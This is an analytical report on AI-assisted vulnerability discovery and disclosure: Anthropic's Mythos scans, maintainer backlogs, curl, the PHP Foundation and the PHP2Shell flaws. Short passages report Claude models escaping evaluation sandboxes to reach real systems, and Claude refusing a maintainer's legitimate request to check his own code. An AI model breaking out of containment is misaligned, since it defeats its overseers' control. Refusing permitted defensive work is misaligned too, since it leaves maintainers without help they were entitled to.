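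Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by then. Most were real, but only 1,094 were still rated high or critical after the check. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The ratings were less accurate in the larger sample, where about three in ten of the real flaws turned out to be less serious than the model had rated them.

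Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to maintainers, including 530 that it considered high or critical. Maintainers had patched 75 of those 530. The company gave three reasons for the low number: the 90-day deadline had not yet passed, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers receiving the reports already had too many.

Anthropic (2026) now keeps these counts on a public dashboard. The figures for 2 November cover all severities and all Claude models.

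| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Findings reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

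Outside firms had reviewed about one in six candidates. More than 4,000 of the findings they confirmed are not among the reports sent after a review. Someone had already reported some of these bugs, and others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Of all the reports sent, 63% had skipped outside review. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the bugs reported to them.

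According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the firms' 94.2% success rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they lie outside the threats the project tries to defend against. The rate measures how often the model describes real behaviour, which is a lower standard than finding bugs worth fixing.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, calls the results "a staggering failure" in the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity counts 217 fixes, the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. That number had risen by only 15 since September, while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000. The dashboard's figure of 629 fixes is probably more accurate. Garrity's own search found 442 CVE numbers that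 trace back to Anthropic, so the ledger evidently omits many findings that are already public. But even 629 is a small share of what Anthropic has reported.

The ledger's duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own findings, so the rise suggests that the candidate total contains many repeats. Garrity also takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending, but under this definition it is weak evidence of that.

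Only two of the 442 flaws have turned up in real attacks, which Garrity treats as evidence against the warnings that came with the launch. That may be right, but one would also hope to see a low number if private reporting worked.

### The rules for reporting a flaw

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company itself finds in open-source software and in closed software it has permission to examine. OpenAI has its own policy, and neither company's rules bind the other.

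Under Anthropic's policy, a human security researcher generally reviews and confirms a finding before the report goes out. Usually, one of six outside firms reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes the report. The report states that an AI system found the flaw and, where possible, includes a suggested patch labelled with its origin. Before sending many reports to one project, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with the project's maintainers.

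The deadlines of 30 and 45 days that apply from January 2027 have exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, which may be extended by another seven. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, the company generally waits 30 days before it publishes the full technical details, so that users can install the fix. It usually accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is, unless there is credible evidence of an attack.

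In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed its 90-day limit without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension is considerate towards overworked volunteers, but it weakens the threat of publication, and Schneier thinks the whole compromise depends on that threat.

The main exception to human review is OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October for important open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human capacity to check findings as the bottleneck. Projects that enrol get reports straight from the models, which leaves the sorting to their maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The new publication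 deadlines do not apply to these unreviewed findings. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published scanner reports were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

The policy limits Claude through its procedure rather than a list of prohibited actions. Outside the exceptions, Claude cannot decide by itself that a finding is real and send it to a maintainer. Any patch it writes is only a suggestion, and the company decides on publication. During the searches that Carlini and colleagues describe, the model also worked in a container with no connection to the outside world. But containers can fail, and Anthropic's *Security* page lists a July 2026 investigation into three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an evaluation and accessed real systems.

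Most findings remain secret for months, so Anthropic uses cryptographic hashes to let outsiders check its claims later. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes completely if anyone alters the document. Anthropic first publishes only the hash of each flaw's description. When the secrecy ends, it publishes the description, and anyone can compute the hash again and compare. A match shows that the company did not rewrite the finding after publishing the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that Anthropic was right to wait.

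### Who decides what

Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic changed this in May. Partners may now share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers or the public at their discretion, provided they follow responsible-disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that financial regulators had privately pressed for the change because the old rule excluded most of them.

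| Decision | Who makes it now |
|---|---|
| Who may use the model for security work | Anthropic, unless the US government restricts access |
| Which software to search | Anthropic for its own scans; partners for their own systems and for open-source code |
| Whether a finding is real | Firms that Anthropic hires; the maintainer, when a report has skipped that check |
| When to tell the maintainer | Anthropic for its own findings, at a pace it tries to agree on |
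| How serious the flaw is | Usually the maintainer |
| How to fix it, and whether to issue an advisory | The maintainer; a partner for its own code |
| When to publish | Anthropic for its own findings; partners for theirs |

Anthropic therefore controls the beginning and end of the process for its open-source scans, while maintainers control the middle, where most of the delay occurs. Maintainers did not ask for most of this work, and the rule that lets them set a vulnerability's severity does not pause the disclosure deadline.

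### Access since April

In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released two successors. Claude Mythos 5 remained restricted. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general release with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Within days the US government put export controls on both, so Anthropic no longer had the final say over who could use them. The government lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, on 30 June, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, but the Commerce Secretary warned that they could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

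In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), Anthropic let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive its output, but did not let them give the model instructions directly. The company also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work.

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a broader arrangement in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) lists these as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized level. Users outside the program get models whose safeguards block most security work, including some that is harmless.

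The current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its test environment.

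Anthropic now restricts what people may do with the model, rather than restricting the model itself as it did in April. It still keeps some capability to itself. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, that came from an internal research model the company has not released.

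### The case for developer control

A developer can keep a model's dangerous skill from everyone by delaying its release. Nobody can do this once the model's weights are public, and a government would first have to learn that the model exists. Waiting also gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. Mozilla removed 271 from Firefox while the public, including attackers, had no access to Mythos Preview. Had Anthropic released the model to everyone on 7 April without adequate safeguards, anyone who bought an account could have searched for the same vulnerabilities while Mozilla was still fixing them.

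A developer with money can also pay to have its findings checked. Volunteer maintainers cannot hire six security firms, and without such firms they would have to sort out the false reports themselves. Finally, a single finder with one public policy is easier to deal with than hundreds of finders who each set their own terms. Maintainers of 680 projects can look up in that policy how long they have and what happens if they need more time.

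These advantages depend on the developer behaving well, and most would disappear if it changed its mind. In April, for example, Carlini and colleagues promised that Anthropic would announce it before relaxing human review, but no outside body can hold the company to that promise.

### Who gets protected first

The most obvious complaint is that a private company chose which organisations would be safer than others. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Project Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies" and calls for urgent government action. A hospital with its own ageing software gained nothing from the programme unless it also used software that a partner maintained.

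Anthropic answers that it chose partners whose software other people depend on. A fix to a widely used browser or operating system also protects the hospital, once somebody installs it. That is a good reason to begin with large suppliers, and the open-source scans extended the benefit to projects with no money. But it is a weaker reason for letting Anthropic choose alone. The company seems to recognise this, since it suggested in its launch statement that an independent body bringing together the public and private sectors might eventually be the best home for such work. Under the October arrangement, more organisations can apply, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

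### The interest in selling the model

Anthropic also sells the model it describes as dangerous. A warning that a model can break into every major operating system also advertises it, and each new flaw found gives companies another reason to buy scans. After the launch, Garrity wondered whether the project was largely marketing, because it came with so little evidence.

More evidence is now available, including a finding on exploitation from Epoch AI, an outside organization, that supports the central claim. The hashes make it harder to rewrite findings later, and the dashboard includes unflattering numbers as well as good ones. Still, Anthropic pays the firms that confirm its findings and chooses which totals to publish. It also gave up sales by not releasing Mythos Preview widely, so it had commercial reasons both for and against a wide release, and outsiders can't easily tell how much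 these influenced the decision.

### Rivals and the value of a head start

Anthropic's rules apply only to Anthropic, and its rivals have made separate choices. A September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, while Google was limiting Gemini Cyber to vetted defenders. Uren (2026) objects in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that one company cannot confine an ability that others will soon give away. With an eight-month lag on security benchmarks, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview in December 2026.

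In April, Anthropic predicted that others would soon catch up, and it offered defenders a head start. It never claimed that it could keep the capability scarce. Uren's objection refutes the idea of permanent control, but a temporary advantage can still be worth having, provided defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

It plainly was for Mozilla, but the answer is much less clear for open source, because most of the reported flaws were still unpatched in November and tens of thousands of candidates had not had an outside review. In June, VulnCheck warned that adversaries might find and exploit some of these before Anthropic got to them. Sending everything at once would not have solved the problem, because several maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. Anthropic has since shortened its deadlines and offered unreviewed reports to projects that want them. Both changes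 move flaws out of its queue faster but leave more of the work to maintainers.

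## Open-source maintainers and the gap between finding and fixing

By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and many other finders were also sending them reports. Rclone, a program that copies files to and from cloud storage, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, estimated that about 75% of that month's reports contained something that needed attention (quoted in Willison, 2026), so he could not dismiss them as noise. They took up a huge amount of his time, even with AI tools to help.

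### What the figures count

Nobody has a single measure of the gap between finding and fixing, but several organisations measure parts of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August, and Greig's *Google* (2026) gives its main results. Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) covers January to June. Two news stories, Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) and Townsend's *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (2026), report figures from the security company Rapid7 for July to September.

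| Figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August | Greig | Flaws that became public in that month |
| 141, against 127 in all of 2025 | Greig | Flaws that both became public and came under attack in the period |
| 495 | Garrity | Flaws of any age that VulnCheck added to its list of attacked flaws |
| 23%, down from 29% in 2025 | Garrity | Share of those flaws with signs of an attack by the day their CVE entry appeared |
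| 80 days, down from 120 | Garrity | Median time from the CVE entry to a place on VulnCheck's list |
| 71% | Pogorelec | Share of exploitation that began within a week of disclosure |
| 3 days | Townsend | Average time to exploitation for high-severity flaws |

Public disclosures roughly doubled between January and August. In October, EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that VulnCheck was about to publish research showing twice as many discoveries as a year earlier, with AI contributing. But many of the disclosures Google counted came from a few vendors, including Oracle and the router firmware company Totolink. The totals also leave out flaws found but not published, such as most of the candidates in Anthropic's queue.

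It is less clear whether attacks have kept pace. Garrity found that new CVE entries rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly attacked flaws rose only 10%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. Google's count shows a much steeper rise, averaging almost 18 attacked flaws a month in 2026, against fewer than 11 in 2025. Both may be right, because Google counts only recent flaws and its data include July and August, when disclosures were highest. Google attributes the rise to attacks on flaws that were already public, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. It suspects that attackers are using AI to compare old and new versions of programs.

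The figures for speed differ sharply, probably because VulnCheck and Rapid7 are looking at different flaws. Half of VulnCheck's took more than 80 days, while 71% of Rapid7's took less than a week. A third of VulnCheck's list concerns systems for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins, and the list includes old flaws that attackers first used long after publication. Anyone who runs a well-known product that faces the internet should probably plan for attacks within days of publication. In one of Google's cases, an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group was using it in attacks within four days of publication, and five more were within seven days.

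*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports from Google's data that half of the flaws AI discovers allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that other flaws allow it less often. But attackers do not yet seem to prefer the flaws AI finds. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in the period.

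The number of published exploits is a poor measure of the number of attacks. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that by mid-August, VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, 87% of the total for all of 2025. They rejected GitHub postings most often because the postings contained no exploit code.

*SoK* has the longest data series on time to fix. The median has hardly changed since 2016, although discovery has become much faster. *SoK* measures from the report to the vendor's release of a fix and excludes the time users take to install it.

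### How a backlog grows

A hypothetical project receives 40 valid reports a month and can fix 15. Its backlog grows by 25 a month, so after six months 150 flaws are open. Even if the reports then stopped, the maintainers would need ten more months to fix them.

Maintainers would start missing deadlines much sooner if the deadlines were shorter. If they fix flaws in order of arrival, a report that comes in after two months has 50 others ahead of it and waits more than three months, so it misses a 90-day deadline. If the deadline is 30 days, reports start to miss it in the third week. A shorter deadline therefore makes more unfixed flaws public unless it also gets somebody to fix them faster. In practice, maintainers deal with the worst flaws first and let minor ones wait, but they have to read a report before they know how serious the flaw is.

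Extra help at one stage can create a queue at the next. Suppose an agent helps the same maintainers write fixes for all 40 flaws each month, but they can test and release only 20. Reports no longer pile up, but after six months 120 fixes are waiting to be tested and released. A fix doesn't protect users until it is released, and if it sits in public code before then, it may leave them worse off because attackers can read it.

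Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, has been looking for security fixes that maintainers have added to a project's main code but not to the version people install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, an interview with Bressers (2026), Nisimi reports finding thousands of them. Copying a fix into each supported version is mostly manual work, and small teams often neglect it. Many of these fixes mention a security advisory number, which makes them easy to search for.

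Similar delays have appeared later in the process. Craig-Wood used to get a CVE number from GitHub in two or three days, but now waits three or four weeks and releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the notes. Debian, a widely used operating system, packages curl for its users. For one curl flaw, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* page lists its development versions as fixed and its two stable releases as still vulnerable.

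The operator of an affected system may not know whose fix to wait for. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, describes a meeting with a large US power company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows computer. The company asked for help updating it, but Stenberg had to refuse because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker could replace it safely.

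### curl closes its bounty

curl's first problem with AI was false reports. The project had paid for valid vulnerability reports since April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on Stenberg's blog, gave 31 January 2026 as the last day and described the closure as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's view that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. A model can write a plausible report in minutes, and showing that it is wrong usually takes a maintainer much longer. Even a small chance of payment can therefore make false reports worth sending.

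Reports became less frequent at first. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, was unsure whether this would last, since curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and some worthless AI reports were still arriving. In March the project moved back to HackerOne, without the payments. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) summarises Stenberg's account of what happened next. The number of reports doubled again, and nearly all showed signs of AI help, but they were much better. About 15 or 16% turned out to be vulnerabilities, a return to an earlier rate.

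Five in six reports are still not vulnerabilities. In one week in April, the project received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. But many of the others now describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, which a maintainer may still want to know about. The end of the bounty may have helped by driving away people who only wanted money. Better models probably account for more of the improvement, since maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen it too.

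Better reports led curl to fix more flaws. Its June release fixed 18, then a record for the project, including one that was 25 years old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) traces them to a community search that began after Mythos Preview found a single curl flaw in May. The next release fixed nine and the one after that was due to fix 22, for a total of 49 in three releases. Stenberg had earlier expected close to 50 for the whole year. Most of the flaws were minor, with all 18 in June rated low or medium severity and only one of the later 22 rated high.

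In July, between the first two of those releases, curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports, a break they called a "summer of bliss". The project assigns its own CVE numbers, and the rules for organisations that do so require a response within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg thought the organisation above curl in the CVE system could assign a number in an emergency, and none arose. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. The maintainers rested, went back to features they had neglected, and remembered why they enjoyed the work.

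Stenberg said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But he said nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained anything from it, though he would be surprised if they had. The pause did not stop anyone from finding flaws in curl, and he expected a rush of saved-up reports in August, many of them duplicates.

### The PHP Foundation sends help with its reports

The PHP Foundation supports PHP, the programming language behind many websites. With a six-month grant, it hired a security engineer to scan widely used PHP software with AI and help maintainers deal with the results. The foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* describes the start of that work. The engineer and volunteers scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded packages and nearly all the big frameworks, spoke with 35 maintainers and passed on hundreds of possible vulnerabilities. Nearly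 a hundred fixes were soon public, counting one repair shared by about 200 code repositories as a single fix.

All the maintainers who approached the engineer offered to check the findings themselves. He mostly gave them reproducers, small tests that trigger a suspected flaw, and let them decide whether each flaw was a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or a mistake. They then disclosed the flaws on their own terms and timetable. He received only one negative reaction, and had not yet managed to reach one person.

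These results look better than the fix rate for Anthropic's reports, but the two are hard to compare. The foundation does not say how many of its hundreds of findings were valid, and maintainers who come forward are likely to have time to act. Still, the method saves maintainers a good deal of work. It also gives them access to models they could not otherwise use, since some found that ordinary models refused to help them test a possible vulnerability.

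PHP itself was harder. The foundation reports that agents produce noticeably worse results on a language's core than on libraries with clearer boundaries. The engineer had not yet had much time to help with PHP's core, which contained the serious flaws behind the October 2026 emergency.

In August, the PHP Foundation published a guide for maintainers who have just received a report. It begins with the maintainers' authority to set the scope and timetable and to judge whether a report is valid. Reports from the foundation's own team have already been through triage, but the maintainer still decides whether they are valid. The guide also says maintainers should acknowledge a report within a few days, because well-meaning finders who hear nothing eventually publish on their own.

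Most of the practical advice is about keeping the vulnerability secret until a fix is out. Maintainers should prepare the fix in a private copy of the project, search for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and release the fixed version before publishing the advisory. The advisory should follow within hours, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw before users are warned. Maintainers should not wait for a CVE number, which takes weeks.

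Advisories matter in PHP because Composer, the tool that installs PHP packages, by default blocks versions that a published advisory lists as vulnerable. GitHub's reviewers can take days or weeks to pass an advisory on to Composer, so the guide describes a faster route for maintainers through a separate public database.

### Madhavapeddy's flaw

Anil Madhavapeddy is a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml and cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. In August 2026, the trading firm Jane Street told him privately that cohttp had a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor request files outside the folder a web server is supposed to share. The person who found the flaw had used Claude Fable.

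Before studying the proposed patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked his own copy of Claude to look for problems in how the code handled file paths (*Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, 2026). Claude refused on security grounds because he was not in Project Glasswing. He gave the task to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which found several related flaws. His agent then wrote an exploit and tried it on a server on his own machine, all in under a minute.

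He needed others to review the fix, so he posted it publicly on GitHub without drawing attention to it. Normally this would have led to a few days of discussion and a release within a week or two. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that used the same trick. He released the patched version on 22 August.

Madhavapeddy's experiment with his own agents is stronger evidence than the path traversal requests. The timing of those requests makes it likely that somebody was watching the repository, but not certain, because automated scanners try path traversal on web servers all the time. The experiment is also limited, because Madhavapeddy knew that a flaw existed and in which part of the code, and he could recognise a correct answer. An outsider who heard a rumour would know less, and some rumours are false, but checking a wrong guess takes an attacker only a few minutes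 of computing.

He also cites an older experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent built on GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 known flaws. It succeeded with 87% of them when given their public descriptions, but with only one (7%) without. Knowing where to look let even a model far weaker than current ones exploit most of the flaws. Madhavapeddy's agent needed only a rough idea of the type of mistake.

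This weakens embargoes, which protect users by making attackers search the whole program. Small slips used to matter less, because an attacker with a vague clue still needed weeks of skilled work to find the flaw. Now a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten branch of the code may give an attacker enough to find it quickly. Madhavapeddy concludes that conventional embargoes no longer give maintainers extra time. Schneier (2026) passed the warning on to his readers in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*.

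Madhavapeddy also supports his conclusion with Google's *M-Trends* report, which puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, or a week before the patch, down from about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. But a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull a mean below zero, so the typical attack may still begin after the patch. VulnCheck found signs of an attack by publication day for fewer than a quarter of the attacked flaws in its data.

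Embargoes are weaker than they were, but some secrecy still works. In October, Stenberg announced a week ahead that curl's next release would fix a high-severity flaw. He gave the CVE number and release date but nothing about where the flaw was. People were already searching curl for serious flaws, so attackers learned little from this. The PHP Foundation similarly advises that a project may announce that a security release is coming, but should not name the component, the symptom or the affected versions.

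### Shorter embargoes, faster releases or fewer people told

Anthropic and Project Zero have chosen to shorten embargoes, which puts pressure on vendors that could fix flaws faster. For the project with 40 reports and 15 fixes, a shorter embargo mainly means that more flaws become public before they have a patch. Brockmeier (2025) reports in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* that the maintainer of libxml2, a library many programs use to read structured documents, rejected embargoes altogether. Companies and governments depend on the library, according to the article, but do little to support it. Without embargoes, a volunteer doesn't have to work to other people's deadlines, but users may learn about a flaw when they can do nothing about it.

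Faster releases help more directly because they let users protect themselves sooner. When curl's maintainers learned of its high-severity flaw, they moved the next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October. But a rushed patch can break something else, and Madhavapeddy points out that writing a security fix without such side effects takes more work than writing an exploit. Large companies can also deliver updates more directly than he can. Google can send small ones straight to Chrome users, while OCaml's maintainers have no control over the computers that run their code.

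Telling fewer people about a vulnerability may leave fewer clues to it. If Madhavapeddy had prepared his fix in a private copy, as the PHP Foundation advises, nobody could have learned about it from the public repository. But he would have had fewer reviewers, and he would have had to run the project's automatic tests separately, because GitHub does not run them in these private copies.

Maintainers who keep a vulnerability secret must also choose whom to tell early. Before its October release, the curl project planned to alert a private mailing list for makers of operating systems, along with its paying support customers. The operating system makers need time to prepare their own updates, which eventually benefit everyone. Telling customers early is harder to justify on safety grounds, though they help pay for the maintenance that everyone else gets free.

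A reader's summary on Schneier's blog lists Madhavapeddy's proposals as private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching", in which a network company blocks requests that match a known attack before they reach the server. Virtual patching would suit cohttp, because the attack arrives as a web request, but it wouldn't help with a flaw that an attacker triggers with a malicious file on someone's laptop.

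Preparing a fix privately and releasing it quickly work well together, because a fix kept private for two days has little time to leak. Both require someone with time to do the work, and shortening the deadline does not make anyone available.

### The case for letting maintainers decide

Maintainers usually know best whether a report is right, because they know what the program guarantees and which inputs it is supposed to trust. They can therefore tell a vulnerability from one of Stenberg's "just bugs". Outsiders get such things wrong even with good intentions. In April 2026, the maintainers of PHPUnit, a testing tool, published an advisory that listed the exact versions with a flaw. According to the PHP Foundation, GitHub silently replaced these with broad ranges. Composer then blocked the installation of any older version, including all of PHPUnit 11, which never had the flaw.

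Maintainers also do the work and are held responsible for the results. If a hurried patch breaks a thousand websites, the owners complain to the project, not to the finder who set the deadline. A project with its own process can also move faster than one that waits for others. *a CVE dispute* (2026), also on Stenberg's blog, explains that curl can assess a report, grade it and number it without involving any outsider. It also notes that curl's team doesn't know how each user runs the program, so the team grades a flaw only from curl's point of view, and a particular user may reasonably see it as more serious.

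The main objection is that users bear the risk when a maintainer is too busy to act or has gone away. Users did not choose the maintainer, and many don't know the program is on their computers. A researcher who found a serious flaw in curl on 2 July had nowhere official to report it for a month. In the October PHP emergency, four weeks passed between the first report and PHP's acknowledgement, according to the finders' timeline in Willison. An agent working for a criminal could have found the same flaws during those weeks.

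One reply is that if the decision were taken away from maintainers, somebody else would still have to write the patch and understand what it might break. Agents can help, but their patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, as happened with the flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. This is a good answer when the maintainer is overloaded, because more help is then more useful than a new decision-maker. The PHP Foundation has shown that a helper can find flaws, reproduce them and suggest fixes while leaving the decisions to the maintainers.

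Maintainers' knowledge of the code is a weaker reason to leave them in charge when they never read the report. The PHP Foundation looks for other people who can step in when a project needs them, and open-source licences let anyone publish a repaired copy. But a repaired copy protects only users who hear about it and switch, and the missing maintainer still controls the usual update channel. Deadlines and outside coordinators exist largely for this situation. They leave the maintainer in charge as long as the maintainer responds, and the foundation's guide assumes the same arrangement when it warns against silence.

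Defenders of maintainer control can also ask why the duty should fall on volunteers when the users include some of the richest companies in the world. Apple has shipped curl with its computers for 25 years and, according to Stenberg, has never sponsored the project or bought support from it. Stenberg had promised to keep helping paying customers during curl's month without reports, so any worried company could have signed a support contract, but no new customer did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried, though some may not have known they were using curl.

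## PHP2Shell: a coalition coordinates disclosure

In October 2026, PHP's maintainers fixed two flaws that could let a stranger without a password run code on a web server. They had far more help than most maintainers get. A coalition led by OpenAI tried for ten weeks to keep the flaws secret while security companies and governments prepared, but the secret got out in the last few days.

People call the two flaws PHP2Shell. Both involve how PHP handles errors during a visitor's request. PHP limits the memory each request may use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a request that reached this limit at the wrong moment could leave some internal data half prepared, which PHP would later treat as complete. In the second flaw, an error at the wrong point left PHP relying on memory that had belonged to an earlier request.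 Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) compares this to a hotel clearing a room without canceling the old key card.

Both flaws have a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10. The security company Wiz estimates that about 70% of websites use PHP. According to The Hacker News, the risk was highest for sites that run PHP inside the Apache web server, because there the attack works before any of the site's own code runs.

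### A repair that stalled

Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* traces the history back to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier PHP flaw involving the memory limit and considered his exploit too dangerous to publish. In 2020, somebody reported that PHP failed to clean up temporary files after running out of memory, but nobody treated it as important.

In 2024, the German government funded PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer contracted by the PHP Foundation saw the first signs of the memory-limit flaw. The developers could imagine an attack but could not find a way to carry one out, and they had other bugs with clear effects.

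The PHP security team, which runs separately from the Foundation, was responsible for choosing a repair. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a mix of community members and developers paid by the Foundation. The team developed several possible repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. Because the team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and also blames a lack of resources. The team has since begun deciding by majority.

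Nobody seems to have chosen to leave the flaw in place. But a few objections can stop a repair when a group needs consensus, and without a working attack, the objections were more concrete than the danger.

### What the expert and the models each did

Patch the Planet is OpenAI's programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. It brings in outside security firms and, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), gives projects access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. Calif, one of the firms, says it joined at OpenAI's invitation and picked PHP as a high-impact target. Esser put the firm in touch with Volker Dusch, the PHP Foundation's AI security engineer, who agreed to take part. The Foundation says that it got PHP into the programme itself. By either account, someone on PHP's side agreed to the search before it began, whereas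 most of the reports Anthropic sent to open-source projects came from searches the projects had not agreed to beforehand.

Calif's researcher Ryan Austin began searching PHP for vulnerabilities on 30 July. The firm did not expect to find anything critical. Other people had already searched PHP extensively with AI, the Foundation had helped to scan it with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and Calif had previously found nothing that worked against PHP's default settings.

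Austin knew Esser's old work and used it to steer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol towards what happens when PHP runs out of memory. Within days he had his first working attack, on the website software WordPress. Calif then found two more routes that made the attack work reliably on common PHP setups. Austin reported it on 11 August.

The models helped with the long middle part of the work by working through failed tests and proposing the next experiment, according to Popular AI. Wiz's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and their own tool, Wiz Atlas, to look for variants, adapt exploits and check the patches. Austin warns that generic prompts will not make a model uncover every vulnerability. PHP's history partly supports him, since the Foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, rather than the earlier Mythos scan, with making the full danger clear.

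However, OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on the same day as Calif, and Wiz sent further attack routes on 24 August. Calif and OpenAI proved within hours of each other what PHP's developers could not prove in 2024, so the necessary knowledge was probably not confined to one man who remembered 2004. The overlap also fits Anthropic's report that different finders now often find the same bug.

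### Why the fix took ten weeks

The official release came 71 days after Austin's report. The Foundation says the fix became the top priority of everyone on its staff who worked on security. That seems inconsistent with the four weeks PHP took to acknowledge the first report. People can work on a flaw long before anyone sends a formal reply, but a finder who hears nothing for a month can't tell whether they are.

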